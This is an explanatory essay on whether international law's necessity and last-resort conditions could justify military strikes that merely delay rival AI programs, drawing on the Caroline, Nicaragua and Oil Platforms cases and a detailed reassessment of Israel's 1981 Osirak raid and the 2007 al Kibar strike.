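# Necessity and last resort for strikes that only delay AI programs

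## What do necessity and last resort require before a state may strike first?

In the international law of self-defence, necessity means that a state may use force only when it needs to do so to end or avert an armed attack. Last resort is the part of that condition that requires the state to have exhausted peaceful means, unless they would not work. A separate condition, proportionality, limits the force to what is needed to end or avert the attack. These rules developed around raids, invasions and attacks on ships, where a successful defence stops the attack. They are harder to apply to the bombing of a program that its owner can rebuild, because the bombing may only delay it. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor raised this problem, as did the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

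A strike on a data center may only delay an AI program, which consists of the people, chips, data centers, code and trained models with which a state or company develops advanced AI. Delay here means the extra time the program needs to reach a given capability because of the strike. If bombs destroy the chips used to train and run models, the owner has to find, install and power new ones. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in files that people can copy. Engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state from which an interrupted training run can resume. If no copy of the weights exists elsewhere, the owner has to train the model again from the start. No court has ruled on such a strike, so the law has to come from older disputes about rebels, mines and oil platforms.

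### The ban on force and its exception

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in a way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), written by a committee of more than thirty international lawyers, concludes that this ban applies even to force that takes no land and topples no government. On that reading, it would cover a single night's bombing of a data center. According to the report, the drafters included the quoted phrase to recognise the equal sovereignty of weaker states, and added the wording about the UN's purposes to prevent loopholes. Economic pressure is not force in the Charter's sense, though it can breach other rules, such as the duty not to intervene in another state's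 affairs. Export controls on chips are therefore much easier to justify legally than bombing.

The Charter allows force in two cases: when the Security Council authorises it, and under Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. A state that has suffered a wrong may defend itself against a repeat of it, but may not use force to retaliate or punish.

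Self-defence under Article 51 depends on an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how serious the attack must be. The International Court of Justice (2003), the UN's court for disputes between states, counts only "the most grave forms of the use of force". *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), which lawyers usually call the Chatham House Principles after the London institute that published it, rejected any threshold of intensity. It grew out of a questionnaire and a meeting of British academics and practitioners, and is not binding. The International Law Association committee took a position between these two, with a low threshold that includes most uses of force likely to cause casualties or significant property damage.

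Building a powerful model is not an armed attack on any of these views. Wilmshurst required the attacker to have both the intention and the capability to attack, and the attack to consist of force. Economic damage alone would not count, even if a computer virus paralysed a stock exchange. The International Law Association committee, writing thirteen years later, allowed that some cyber operations might strain the limit to physical force, so that limit may change. But a government that fears only a rival's economic or scientific lead has no claim under Article 51, so the question of last resort does not arise. The nearest analogy in Wilmshurst's text is possessing weapons of mass destruction, which does not in itself give another state a right of self-defence if there is no hostile intent to attack. However, the difficulty of judging intent, and the consequences of judging it wrongly, bear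 on how imminent the danger is.

### From the Caroline to the oil platforms

Discussions of necessity usually start with an incident of 1837, when British forces entered United States territory and destroyed the Caroline, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, set out his government's terms in two letters to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, in the summer of 1842. On 27 July he wrote that Britain had to show that its forces did "nothing unreasonable or excessive", even if the necessity of the moment allowed them to cross the border. On 6 August he limited the exception for self-defence to cases in which the necessity is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

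Taken literally, Webster's formula would rule out almost any planned operation, because staff officers who spend months choosing a route to a reactor or a data center have had time to deliberate. The formula also predates Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Gardam's *Necessity, Proportionality and the Use of Force by States* explains that nineteenth-century states regarded war as a sovereign right, and that legal rules covered only hostile measures short of war. A government could remove doubts about a measure's legality by declaring war. Modern lawyers still use Webster's words but interpret them less strictly. The International Law Association committee reads "no choice of means" as requiring that force be the only effective measure available, a test that a planned operation can pass, at least in principle.

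The International Court of Justice addressed necessity in 1986 in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, known as the Nicaragua case. Nicaragua had sued the United States over the mining of its waters, attacks on its ports and oil installations, and American support for the contra rebels. The United States answered that it was defending El Salvador and other states, but the court rejected that justification by twelve votes to three. The court said that, under a well-established customary rule, self-defence warrants only "measures which are proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it". It also held that states have no right of collective armed response to acts that fall short of an armed attack.

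In the same judgment, the International Court of Justice also interpreted a treaty of friendship between the two states, which left each free to take measures necessary to protect its essential security interests. The Court held that such measures had to be "not merely useful but 'necessary'", and noted that the treaty did not refer to measures that a party *considers* necessary. Delaying a rival's program is clearly useful to a state that fears it, but by this standard usefulness is not enough. The ruling concerned a treaty clause, not Article 51, so it only indicates how the judges understood the word "necessary".

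Ten years later, the Court repeated in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that necessity and proportionality are conditions of self-defence under customary international law. The opinion reinforced the rule but added little detail. The Court gave more detail in 2003, when it had to judge a choice of target.

*Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice's summary of its own judgment, describes two American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the war between Iran and Iraq. On 16 October 1987, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later, American forces attacked the Reshadat platforms. On 14 April 1988, the warship USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine, and four days later the US Navy attacked the Salman and Nasr complexes. The United States maintained that the platforms reported on passing ships, relayed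 military communications and served as bases for helicopter and boat attacks.

The International Court of Justice found that the United States had not proved an armed attack by Iran. That was enough to defeat the plea of self-defence, but the Court also considered necessity, a requirement it called "strict and objective", with no room for a "measure of discretion". Even if the platforms did everything the United States alleged, the Court was not satisfied that attacking them was a necessary response to the missile and the mine. Two facts counted against the United States. It had complained to Iran repeatedly about minelaying and attacks on neutral shipping, but there was no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. Its forces had also hit one platform as a "target of opportunity", though nobody had previously identified it as a proper military target.

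The judgment does not require a state to complain before using force, but the judges treated the silence as evidence that the United States itself had not seen the platforms as something it needed to hit. A court could draw the same inference about a government that wants to strike a rival's data center if it has protested for years about espionage but never about the training runs it now wants to stop. Iran said that the attack shut down the Salman complex for four years, but the length of the shutdown did not help the American case because it had no bearing on the Court's question, which was how the strikes related to the missile and the mine.

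Wilmshurst took "strict and objective" in the ruling to require a good-faith assessment of the facts available at the time, on grounds that others can examine. On that view, a strike does not become unlawful merely because the target recovered faster than the attacker had reason to expect. A government that struck despite having good reason to expect a fast recovery is in a weaker position.

### Whether to use force, and on what

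Necessity depends on whether a state needs to use any force, and whether it needs to use this much force against this target. The oil platforms case shows why these questions need separate answers, since a state can be right about the first and still break the law on the second.

The most quoted wording on whether any force is needed is the third of the Chatham House Principles, under which a state may use force to end or avert an attack only if it has "no practical alternative" that is "likely to be effective". Wilmshurst added in her commentary that all peaceful means must be exhausted or unavailable. The words "likely to be effective" describe the peaceful alternative. Whether the strike itself must also be likely to work is a separate dispute, and it is the central one for strikes that only delay a program.

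Peaceful measures can count as exhausted even if a state has not tried all of them. The International Law Association committee gave the example of a state under a continuing barrage of missiles, which need not open talks first because it cannot reasonably explore them in time and they would be manifestly futile. But force is not necessary if a peaceful measure would protect the state without it. Roberto Ago, who reported on state responsibility to the UN's International Law Commission, said in 1980 that a state has no justification for using armed force if it could have achieved "the same result" without it.

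Ago was writing about halting an attack. His comparison makes a strike that would only delay a rival's program harder to justify, because a peaceful measure would only have to hold the program back for about as long as the bombs would. An inspection agreement or a cut in the supply of chips might do that. No court has applied the test in this way, but this reading follows from its wording.

Wilmshurst's text suggests two different thresholds for how promising a peaceful option must be before a state has to try it. The principle uses the phrase "likely" to be effective, which suggests better than even odds. The commentary refers to measures with "a reasonable chance" of averting the attack, which sounds lower. Suppose diplomats see a one-in-three chance of an agreement to pause a training run. The state could arguably skip that option under the first phrase but not under the second. The choice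 of threshold would decide many cases, since governments rarely face options that are certain to fail. The lower threshold fits better with a rule that treats force as exceptional, at least where the state can try the option without losing its ability to defend itself.

Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at Amsterdam, treats both conditions in his lecture slides *Necessity and Proportionality ad bellum* as limits on where, how and for how long a state may use force, as well as on whether it may begin. Defence against a specific threat from one place does not normally justify attacks far from that place. Suppose a state is about to suffer a drone attack, and a model running in one known data center will direct the drones. Force against that building may be necessary. Bombing a second site, where the rival trains models that have nothing to do with the drones, would fail the test even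 if the first strike passed it. Flattening the first site would also fail if cutting its power for a week would stop the attack just as surely.

Proportionality overlaps with necessity, and lawyers often argue about one under the name of the other. The International Law Association committee separates them. Under necessity, it considers whether the defence requires this force, and under proportionality, it weighs the harm the force does against the legitimate aim of stopping the attack. The committee called it a mistake simply to match the scale of the response to the scale of the attack. Gill still thinks the defence should be roughly commensurate with the attack, and the International Court of Justice seems to have reasoned similarly in the oil platforms case. The court compared the whole American operation of April 1988, which destroyed two Iranian frigates among other things, with the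 damage to one warship, which did not sink and lost no crew, and found the response disproportionate.

### Acting before the attack

All of the Court's cases concerned states that claimed to have suffered an attack already. A state that strikes first has a further difficulty, which lies in the word "occurs" in Article 51. Lawyers read the article in three ways:

- Attack under way: a state may use force only once an armed attack has begun.
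- Attack imminent: a state may also use force against an attack that is about to happen, which is anticipatory self-defence.
- Last window of opportunity: a state may strike when waiting would cost it the last chance of effective defence, even if the attack is not near in time.

The International Court of Justice has not decided whether a state may lawfully respond to an imminent attack, and it left the question open in Nicaragua. The International Law Association committee also called the matter unsettled. It saw growing support for a right to act against manifestly imminent attacks, narrowly understood, but no clear majority of states on either side. Pakistan, Mexico and Turkey were among the governments it listed as opposing any change that would let states act earlier. The committee itself said there "may be reason to accept" defensive measures when objectively verifiable indicators point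 to a specific imminent attack. It briefly dismissed the much wider doctrine that many saw in the policy of George W. Bush's administration after 2001, which covered more distant threats from "rogue states" and terrorists. That doctrine won very limited support, and American policy later returned to requiring an imminent attack.

The first two readings differ less in practice than in theory. Wilmshurst observed that many lawyers who require an actual attack consider one to have begun once active preparations are well advanced and the attacker has the intent and the means. Many who accept anticipatory self-defence require much the same facts. Both groups would probably treat missiles fuelled on the launcher the same way, and neither would accept a research program as grounds for striking first.

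The third reading draws on Wilmshurst's fourth principle, under which a state may use force only when "any further delay" would leave it unable to defend itself effectively. She added that lawyers cannot measure imminence by time alone. A government watching a rival approach a decisive capability could try to rely on the "further delay" wording, but the same principle also requires an imminent attack. According to its commentary, international law provides no basis for using force against threats that have not yet crystallised. The most disputed point in this area of law is how broadly the "further delay" wording can be read without permitting force against such threats.

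The imminence requirement also overlaps with last resort. On Wilmshurst's account, an attack is imminent partly because no time remains for peaceful measures with a reasonable chance of success. The further off the danger is, the harder it is to show that force is the only option left. If a program's dangerous product is still years away, there is time for negotiation, inspection, sanctions and appeals to the Security Council.

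A state that has already suffered an attack has a somewhat stronger legal case for using force. On a narrow view, it may only halt and repel the attack in progress. The International Law Association committee also found significant support for letting it prevent expected further attacks if the attacker has merely paused. Governments in a long conflict therefore have a reason to present a strike on a new program as a continuation of earlier fighting. The committee thought abuse would be limited because the Security Council has more chance to act once the first attack is over, and force is then less likely to be necessary.

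### Other rules with similar names

Military necessity belongs to the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties fight once a conflict has started. The Lieber Code, which the Union army issued in 1863 during the American Civil War, defined it as measures "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" that are also lawful under the laws of war. A commander can satisfy military necessity in a war that his government had no right to begin. Gill points out that a site may also be a lawful target under the law of armed conflict and still be off limits, because the state does not need to hit it to defend itself. This distinction matters for data centers that serve an army.

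The law of state responsibility also has a plea of necessity, which is separate from the necessity requirement in self-defence. It excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. Gardam notes that self-defence responds to an armed attack, whereas a state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Countermeasures are among the measures to try before force. They are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, meant to make another state stop its own unlawful act.

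Last resort also has an older history in ethics. According to Gardam, the idea that force is necessary only after peaceful means have failed goes back to just war writers such as Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist. In that tradition it is a moral condition on going to war, and a person can apply it without asking whether an armed attack has occurred or what Article 51 means. A philosopher might therefore conclude that a strike on a dangerous program was a true last resort even if the law forbade it because no attack was imminent. Conversely, Wilmshurst allowed that a state with every legal right to use force may have reasons of prudence and principle to hold back.

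## Did bombing Osirak delay Iraq's bomb or speed it up?

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16 jets flew over Jordan and Saudi Arabia and bombed a nuclear reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, about twelve miles south-east of Baghdad. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but no Israelis. The French called the reactor Osirak, after the Osiris model it was based on, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz 1. Politicians have cited the raid ever since as proof that one air strike can set a weapons program back by years. Several scholars who have studied the Iraqi evidence doubt this, and some of them think the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Their doubts matter because a government that says it needs to strike to gain time must have some reason to expect a delay, and Osirak is the example governments cite most often.

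### What the bombs destroyed

According to *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a secret CIA assessment written two years after the raid, the bombs wrecked the above-ground containment vessel and control room but did little or no damage to many of the parts below ground. The pilots deliberately spared a smaller research reactor nearby, according to the journalist Kroeger in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*. The CIA thought France could rebuild Osirak in one to three years if Israel did not interfere again. France eventually declined and Iraq never got the reactor back, so the delay to the reactor depended on France's decision as well as Israel's bombing.

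Osirak had not yet started running when Israel bombed it. Israeli intelligence expected it to start between July and November 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to strike before then to avoid releasing radioactive material, former State Department official Bennett Ramberg writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Israel had already tried to talk France out of selling Iraq the reactor. In April 1979, explosions in a French warehouse damaged the reactor core before it could be shipped, but the project continued. Iranian jets bombed the reactor site at Tuwaitha in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but did only minor damage.

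### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually to about 90 per cent for a weapon. They can separate the two kinds with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas, or with powerful magnets, a method called electromagnetic isotope separation. A country that enriches uranium does not need a reactor to make a bomb.

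Making plutonium requires a reactor, in which uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then have to separate the plutonium chemically from the rest of the irradiated uranium. Osirak mattered mainly as a possible source of plutonium. It was also relevant to a uranium bomb, because France had agreed to fuel it with uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is good enough for a weapon.

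Iraq first sought a reactor much better suited to making weapons than the one Israel bombed. According to the fullest account, political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), this was a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water. That September, Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. So Saddam wanted a bomb well before Israel attacked, but this reactor may not have been able to give him one.

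Iraqi engineers could have tried to make plutonium in two ways. They could have replaced parts of the core with fifteen to twenty elements of natural uranium and surrounded the core with a blanket of more uranium, or, less efficiently, irradiated uranium in a hall below the reactor. Experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium these methods would yield each year. Reiter collected most of the estimates, including a very high one by Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid in a 2004 article. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each estimated rate, to produce five kilograms, enough for a small and very sophisticated bomb.

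| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, without a blanket | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| CIA, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | 6 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these. Shortly after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed ten to thirty years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. The raid prevented a great deal if Tamsett's figure is right, but almost nothing before the 1990s if the Research Service's is.

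*The Osirak fallacy* (Betts, 2006) argues that many people overrate the raid because they think a reactor can make bomb material by itself. Iraq would also have needed a separate reprocessing plant to extract plutonium on a significant scale, and Betts says it had made no move towards building one. That last claim may be too strong, since the CIA reported that an Italian-built radiochemistry laboratory had been ready since 1978 and that Iraq was working hard to acquire reprocessing technology, mainly from Italy. But a laboratory is much smaller than a plant that can process a reactor's output, so Betts's main point still holds.

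### Fuel, French staff and inspectors

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons and required it to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors would have visited Osirak every two to four weeks and would probably have installed cameras. French technicians worked at the site all the time and filed daily reports, and the contract called for French personnel to manage the reactor until 1989.

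Reiter explains that to cheat under these conditions, workers would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times to obtain plutonium for a single weapon. Each rod was about a metre long and weighed up to twenty kilograms. They would also have had to rearrange the core, shut the reactor down and falsify its records. The CIA thought it would be very hard for Iraq to build a blanket without the French or the inspectors noticing. It added that running the reactor this way would probably take six loads of fuel instead of three or four, and France could not have missed such an order.

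France could also stop the work by withholding new fuel, which Iraq could not make itself, and it had pledged to do so if it found evidence of misuse. In the late 1970s French engineers had developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only 7 per cent, which was useless for a bomb and poorly suited to making plutonium. Iraq refused it at first, and in 1980 France delivered about twelve kilograms of the original 93 per cent fuel. In December 1981 France decided that any further fuel would be Caramel. Some experts credit the raid for this decision, but Reiter found no solid evidence for that. He points out that François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports than earlier French leaders, had become president a month before the attack.

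Critics of inspection had some evidence for their view. After the Iranian air raid in 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for several months, saying the site was unsafe. In January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout, which could have made cameras useless. Iraqi officials could also have worked between inspections, and frequent removal of irradiated samples is normal at a research reactor. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed through the 1980 episode and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. He also thinks the extra demand for fuel would have exposed Iraq even if nobody saw the plutonium work.

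Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress that the inspections would fail. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, reported in a 1998 article that the Iraqis had believed they could evade the inspectors, but he conceded in 2003 that it was difficult to cheat with that reactor. Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi scientist, called the idea of making plutonium there delusional.

If Reiter is right about the fuel, France could have stopped the reactor from producing a weapon without any bombing. This matters because Roberto Ago argued that force is unnecessary when a state could get the same result without it. But this alternative depended on France's decision to act, which Israel could not make for it.

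### The case for a long delay

Israeli estimates of the delay grew over time. Kroeger reported that Israelis thought at the time of the raid that they had set the threat back by at least three years. Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel later claimed at least a decade. In 2002 the former prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to fifteen years. Iraq had still not built a bomb by then, and it was easy to credit the raid with delay that had other causes, including the 1991 war.

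Peter Ford, an American air force officer, made a more modest claim in his master's thesis, *Israel's Attack On OSIRAQ* (2004). He concluded that Israel gained at least five to ten years, though he accepted that the raid may have strengthened Iraq's desire for a weapon. Israel National News reports the Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam's view that without the raid Iraq would probably have had a nuclear weapon before it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that the United States would then probably not have gone to war over Kuwait.

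Reiter considered Tamsett's article the best argument that the raid caused a substantial delay. The article focuses on Iraq's switch, after the raid, from making plutonium at Osirak to enriching uranium, which brought problems of supply, science and engineering that Iraq never solved. Tamsett argued that without the raid, Iraq could have put the same money and people into secret reactors for making plutonium. He also thought the raid drew attention to Iraq and made it harder for the country to buy sensitive equipment. He took the fact that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 as proof that the raid had worked.

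Reiter answered each of these points. Iraq did begin a secret plutonium reactor, Project 182, in 1985, but probably only because it had lost Osirak, and the work never got beyond theoretical studies. The designers planned to reuse pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the bombed reactor. Iraq also bought a good deal of equipment abroad in the 1980s, including West German centrifuge technology.

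The absence of a bomb in 1991 is also weak evidence that the strike delayed Iraq, because other problems would have held up a bomb made with either plutonium or enriched uranium. Its scientists had not yet fully mastered the explosive lenses that compress the bomb's core, the device that starts the chain reaction, or a warhead small enough for a missile. Reiter concluded that Iraq would probably have had no weapon by 1991 even if Israel had never attacked.

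Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official whom Reiter quotes, defended the raid on different grounds. He thought it only delayed Saddam, but by just enough that Iraq had no bomb when the 1991 war came, after which sanctions and inspections kept him from getting one. This argument requires only a small delay, but it also depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait nine years after the raid, which nobody in Israel could have known about in 1981. Under Wilmshurst's standard, which judges a strike on the facts available at the time, that later benefit would not help justify the raid.

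### Evidence that the raid sped up the program

Saddam gave the weapons effort far more support after the raid than before. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison or under arrest since 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ). In September 1981, three months after the attack, Saddam brought him back to work on the program, which Jafar later ran. According to Jafar, Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that "from today" its goal was to build a weapon in secret.

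Reiter, drawing on Jafar and Hamza, reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion later. These figures need some caution, partly because David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated his experiences in Iraq. Enrichment also takes a great deal of labour and equipment, so part of the increase may reflect a harder method rather than faster progress. Still, such a large increase would be hard to explain without a change in Saddam's commitment.

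Because the raid left Tuwaitha without a running reactor, Iraq also no longer had French managers at the center of its program who could have watched its work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak lay in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise factories. It also taught them to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing, so that workers could rebuild quickly.

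American intelligence lost track of the program. In June 1983, almost two years after Saddam gave Jafar his orders, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. The agency called the raid a significant setback and thought Iraq could not produce material for a bomb before the 1990s without much more foreign help. But it based that forecast on whether Iraq could get a foreign reactor, and Iraq had meanwhile turned to a method that did not need one.

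In August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but may have done more harm than good, according to files described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

Betts sees no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's weapons program, and thinks the raid may have accelerated it. He thinks Saddam might have had a weapon if he had waited another year before invading Kuwait in 1990. Most other estimates put the date later. In 1990 Jafar said he expected Iraq's centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, with enough material for one bomb. Albright thought Iraq could have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to have a thousand.

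The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists after the American invasion of 2003. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she found that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons program but also forced its scientists onto a more difficult and slower technical route. She described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". The new program was also very inefficient, yet within ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon. Her account supports Tamsett's claim that Iraq moved to a harder method, as well as Betts and Reiter's claim that it began to pursue a bomb much more seriously.

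Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter differ somewhat on the years before the raid. Reiter reports, on Hamza's word, that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, so in his account the raid intensified an existing aim. Braut-Hegghammer finds no real weapons program before June 1981. Both accounts could be true, because Saddam may have given an order that nobody turned into an organisation with staff and money. The arrests of Jafar and another senior scientist make that more plausible.

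### Different Iraqs without the raid

The delay is the year in which Iraq would have had a bomb after the raid minus the year in which it would have had one without the raid. Nobody can observe either year, because war cut short the program that followed the raid, and the scenario without a raid is hypothetical. Much of the disagreement among scholars comes from their different assumptions about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed Osirak.

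Albright estimates that Iraq would have had a bomb around 1995 if it had stayed out of Kuwait. Tamsett and Kam imagine that, without the raid, Iraq would have run Osirak from late 1981, hidden plutonium from the French and solved its design problems before the end of the decade. If that had given Iraq a bomb in 1990, the raid would have delayed it by about five years.

Reiter imagines an Iraq that tried to cheat with Osirak and failed because the French either noticed or cut off the fuel. It would probably have started a secret program only some years later. If that program had started in 1985 and taken fourteen years, the same time as from the 1981 raid to a projected first bomb in 1995, Iraq would have had its first bomb in 1999. The raid would then have brought the bomb forward by four years. These dates are only illustrations, but they show how the same evidence about Iraq's actions after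 1981 can support either a delay or an acceleration.

A defender of the raid could object that Iraq might have begun the secret program in 1981 anyway. It was at war with Iran, whose revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in a bomb, and strict inspections at Osirak would have given him another reason to work in secret. In that case the raid blocked the Osirak route to a bomb without causing the secret program. Reiter replies that the attack still pushed Iraq to work secretly, and probably sooner than it otherwise would have.

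The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) argued that anyone who thinks the raid slowed Iraq down must believe that a reactor under inspection was more dangerous than a secret enrichment program. He would rather have faced the reactor. His preference seems right for an outside government that worries about surprise, because it would have had years of warning about Osirak and had almost none about the centrifuges. A government that did not trust the French or the inspectors could reasonably disagree.

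The evidence that Saddam became more determined to build a bomb is better than the evidence for any particular number of years gained or lost. Several Iraqi scientists describe the change, and the staffing and secrecy that followed fit their accounts. The claim that the bombing caused a long delay holds only if Iraq could otherwise have deceived the French staff, the inspectors and its own fuel supplier at the same time, and Reiter gives good reasons to doubt that it could have.

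Israel did not have these scientists' testimony in 1981, but its cabinet had heard some of the same doubts. At a meeting in October 1980, the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a nuclear weapon, according to Ramberg. But Begin thought that if waiting proved to be a mistake, Israel would not survive. To someone who thought that way, a strike that gained even a few years could look worthwhile, whether or not a court would have found it lawful.

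### What ended Iraq's program

In 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait and bombed Iraq's nuclear sites for 43 days. The bombing did not finish the program either. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment (2005) wrote that the program ended only when UN teams on the ground methodically destroyed the equipment. According to Betts, the coalition had bombed and destroyed the installations it knew about, and the inspectors then found a huge infrastructure that Western intelligence had missed entirely.

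Unlike the pilots of 1981, the inspectors could look for sites that were on nobody's target list, take apart the machines they found, and return to check that Iraq was not rebuilding. Iraq let them in because it had lost a war, so inspection should not be treated as a purely peaceful alternative that had been available all along. Still, the inspectors' access to the sites ended the program. The wartime bombing helped make that access possible, but it had left a large part of the program intact.

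Later air strikes had narrower effects. In January 1993, American cruise missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah that had largely survived the war, significantly reducing what remained of Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment work. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq but apparently hit only one site relevant to a nuclear weapon. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941, includes both strikes.

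The 1981 raid also left one route to a bomb partly open because, as Ford noted, Iraq still had bomb-grade uranium. The French fuel stayed in the country under inspection, and before the 1991 war Iraq tried and failed to turn it into a weapon. If it had succeeded, the material for its first bomb would have come from the Osirak project.

### Syria and the wider record

Israel's other peacetime strike on a reactor had a clearer result. In September 2007, its aircraft bombed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet running. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop the IAEA and others from learning more about the site. Few governments condemned the attack, whereas nearly all of them, and the Security Council, had condemned the 1981 raid. Ramberg treats Syria as evidence that bombing can end a nuclear effort if the target country lacks the scientific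 capacity to rebuild.

Fuhrmann points out that when Israel attacked Iraq and Syria, each relied on one main facility that Israel could destroy in a single raid, and neither was about to build a weapon. But Iraq had its own nuclear scientists, a leader prepared to spend billions of dollars, and another route to a bomb that did not need the lost reactor. Syria depended on North Korean help for a plant it could not easily replace.

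The case for bombing was also technically stronger in Syria. The reactor was secret, so there were no French managers on site and no inspectors to deceive. Reiter's main reason for thinking that Osirak would never have produced a weapon therefore does not apply. The Syrian case shows that a strike on one site can have a lasting effect when the owner cannot rebuild the program. It does not refute the sceptics' reading of Osirak, because that reading depends on facts that were different in Syria.

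Most other attacks happened during wars and achieved less. Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in November 1943 and set production back by a few months. In 1991 many American bombs missed Iraqi nuclear plants, and some plants escaped because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. When Good Authority, a political science website, summarised research on the subject, Osirak and al Kibar were the only peacetime strikes since 1941. Two cases are far too few to estimate statistically how long such a strike delays a program.

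The best-known statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010), examines when states attack nuclear programs or seriously consider it, not whether attacks delay those programs or speed them up. Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000, including plans that governments dropped. They found that states were more likely to attack a program or seriously consider it if they had fought its owner before, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fear of retaliation did not deter states, and concern about international condemnation did not appear to affect their willingness to strike.

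Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code. For past violent conflict, they obtained practically the same coefficient as Fuhrmann and Kreps, about 2.84, significant at the 1 per cent level. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether the original data are complete.

If states mostly attack the programs that frighten them most, it is hard to tell whether strikes work, because bombed programs differ from others even before they are bombed. The governments running them may be more determined, or more willing to hide what they do. Simply comparing countries that Israel or the United States bombed with countries that nobody bombed would therefore confuse the effect of the strike with the reasons for it. The dispute over Osirak has the same problem, because Saddam's hostility to Israel was one reason for the raid and would have driven his program even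 if the raid had never happened.

A strike is easiest early in a program, but the danger is then furthest away, so the attacker has the weakest legal claim that an armed attack is imminent. Both peacetime raids hit a single reactor before it began operating, when the state had not yet spread its program over several sites.

### Osirak after the strikes on Iran

After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025, commentators revisited the 1981 raid on Osirak. Fields, who teaches international relations at the University of Southern California, argued that the raid had turned an exploratory effort into a determined drive for the bomb, which Saddam oversaw personally. He thinks Iraq could well have had a weapon by the mid-to-late 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Fields relies heavily on Braut-Hegghammer, so his article supports her interpretation but adds no new Iraqi evidence. A commentary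 in All Israel News praised Israel for doing the Western world's dirty work but acknowledged that Saddam went on to build a massive secret enrichment program.

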